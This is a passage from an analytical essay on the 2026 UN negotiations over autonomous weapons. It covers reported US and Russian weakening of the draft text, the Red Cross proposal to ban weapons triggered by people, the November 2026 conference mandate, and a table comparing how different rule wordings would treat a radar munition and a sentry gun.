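IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) seems to concern this part of the text. It relays a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by artificial intelligence. The December draft contained no requirement in those words. Such a requirement would have been odd, because the group defined autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without intervention, which excludes a weapon that waits for a person to approve each target. The closest provision in the draft was the clause on a human's assessment of legal obligations.

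There is better evidence that the two countries weakened the text more generally. A Reuters report, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026), described their opposition as a threat to any agreement on the last day. Human Rights Watch found that the final text had lost references to design and development, to ethical questions, and to the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of the weapons, according to a summary in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*. The scope had also narrowed from international law in general to the law of war, which would help governments that reject arguments from human rights law. The summary mentions no clause on reviewing targets, and adds that the text still treats human control and judgement as necessary.

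Other delegations' complaints partly support the Post's account. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice, and of the reference to ethical considerations, which the December draft had put in the same clause as the human's legal assessment. Austria said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but didn't name them. Most likely, negotiators cut or weakened the clause on legal assessment, and "a requirement to review targets" is a loose description of that clause. The claim about reviewing targets remains unproven, but the broader claim that the text was weakened is well supported.

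Some less-noticed changes affect what an officer would know about her weapon. The December draft required states to ensure, through testing and training, that people understood the weapon's capabilities, limits and likely effects. On 3 September the chair explained that understanding is hard to ensure, so the new draft would ensure only that the weapon's use and effects "can be understood" (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). He described the adopted report in nearly the same words. France also listed limits on a system's freedom to modify its own mission parameters among the missing elements.

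### The Red Cross, the United Nations and machines that target people

On 25 August 2026, a week before the final session, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the Red Cross committee jointly called for binding rules. According to Politis, they warned that the world is close to a "moral red line", beyond which machines could autonomously select human targets. The Red Cross went further in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), saying that war must be "governed by humans, not machines". A critic like Heller could fairly question whether a machine such as a homing torpedo can govern anything.

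But the rule the Red Cross proposed avoids this problem. It would ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and those whose target profile otherwise represents people. The wording is close to the 1997 mine ban treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine, and nobody thinks a mine makes decisions. A lawyer can apply the rule to a sentry gun by asking what makes the gun fire, without needing a theory of agency.

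The Red Cross's reasons also do not depend on machines deciding. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would pose no significant risk to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects police forces to misuse them, although police may normally use force only as a last resort, and it fears that armed groups and criminals will acquire them.

The ban would not cover a munition whose target profile represents a tank, even though the munition would kill the crew inside. The Red Cross can reply that a tank is much less likely than a human shape to be civilian. It therefore also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are *military objectives by nature*, such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use, and they can lose that status, as when a civilian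 bus that carried soldiers in the morning carries only civilians by the afternoon.

That restriction would rule out software trained to find propane tanks at a petrol station like the one in Zaporizhzhia, but it would not have saved the refugees whose bus broke down beside a radar, because a radar is a military objective by nature regardless of what is next to it.

Several governments do not want new rules of this kind. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for additional prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm done in war. India warned against stigmatising new technologies. Türkiye opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. The United States preferred that states clarify how existing rules apply and exchange information on their practice.

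None of them needed to argue about whether machines decide. The Red Cross's proposed ban on weapons triggered by the people they target would require a government to give up its automatic sentry guns, however it describes what those guns do. This makes the proposal clearer than talk of machines governing war, but also harder to adopt under a consensus rule.

### The conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. Varella counted just over 40 states willing to negotiate on the draft at the start of the March session and over 70 by the end of that week. Midway through the convention's Review Conference of 16 to 20 November, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported 98 states in favour of binding rules. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed to start negotiating a binding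 instrument.

The talks failed to produce a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* relays a Reuters report that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, which around 100 countries supported. The Guardian put more emphasis on Russian objections during the last night, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). It reported that the conference ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday with a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be binding.

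According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the expert group now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status. A binding protocol remains possible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement, but the Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. It pointed to an October resolution in which 163 states at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had called for negotiations on an instrument.

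The General Assembly votes by majority, so it could start talks that Russia and the United States oppose. States also went outside the CCW to negotiate the landmine treaty. But a treaty without the main military powers would not cover many of the relevant weapons, and South Korea and South Africa both argued for keeping the talks in a forum where those powers take part. The agreed phrases about control and judgement currently create no new obligations.

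### What the wordings would permit

Two weapons make the differences between these wordings clearer. One is the officer's radar-hunting munition in the valley, without a radio link. The other is a sentry gun that fires at people by itself. Taking each wording as if it were a binding rule, and leaving aside the rest of the law of war, the results would be roughly these:

| Rule | Radar munition | Sentry gun |
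|---|---|---|
| No machine may decide to kill | Allowed if machines never decide; probably banned if selecting a target counts as deciding | The same |
| People retain responsibility for decisions on use (2019) | Allowed if someone answers for the launch | Allowed if someone answers for switching it on |
| "Good faith human judgement and care" | Allowed if the officer honestly and carefully weighed the risks | Allowed on the same terms |
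| Measures in the December 2025 draft | Probably allowed, with a timer and a limited search area | Doubtful, because the draft restricts use to "military objects" |
| The ICRC's additions | Allowed, because a military radar is a military objective by nature | Banned |

A government that accepted Heller's argument could sign the ban on machines deciding to kill and keep both weapons, because its diplomats could sincerely say that none of its machines had ever decided anything. If the treaty defined "decide" as selecting a target, the same ban would cover many weapons, perhaps including some that navies have used for decades. The definition would determine what the treaty banned, so negotiators might as well make the definition the rule.

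The measures in the December draft apply whether or not machines can make decisions. Before launching the radar munition, the officer would have to be able to anticipate its effects, so she would need to know what else in the valley emits a similar signal. She would also have to limit the area, the duration and the number of attacks. A lawyer could check whether she had met these requirements without establishing who decided to attack the radar.

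Such rules can still be too weak. Under the December draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. The officer's two-hour timer would meet this requirement, so she could launch a munition that nobody can recall, and it could still hit the radar with the bus beside it. If negotiators replaced "and/or" with "and", she would also need a way to deactivate the munition, and somebody who saw the refugees could then stop it.

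The change from "understood" to "can be understood" is similar. A weapon's effects may be clear to anyone who reads its test report, but the officer who launches the weapon may never have seen the report.
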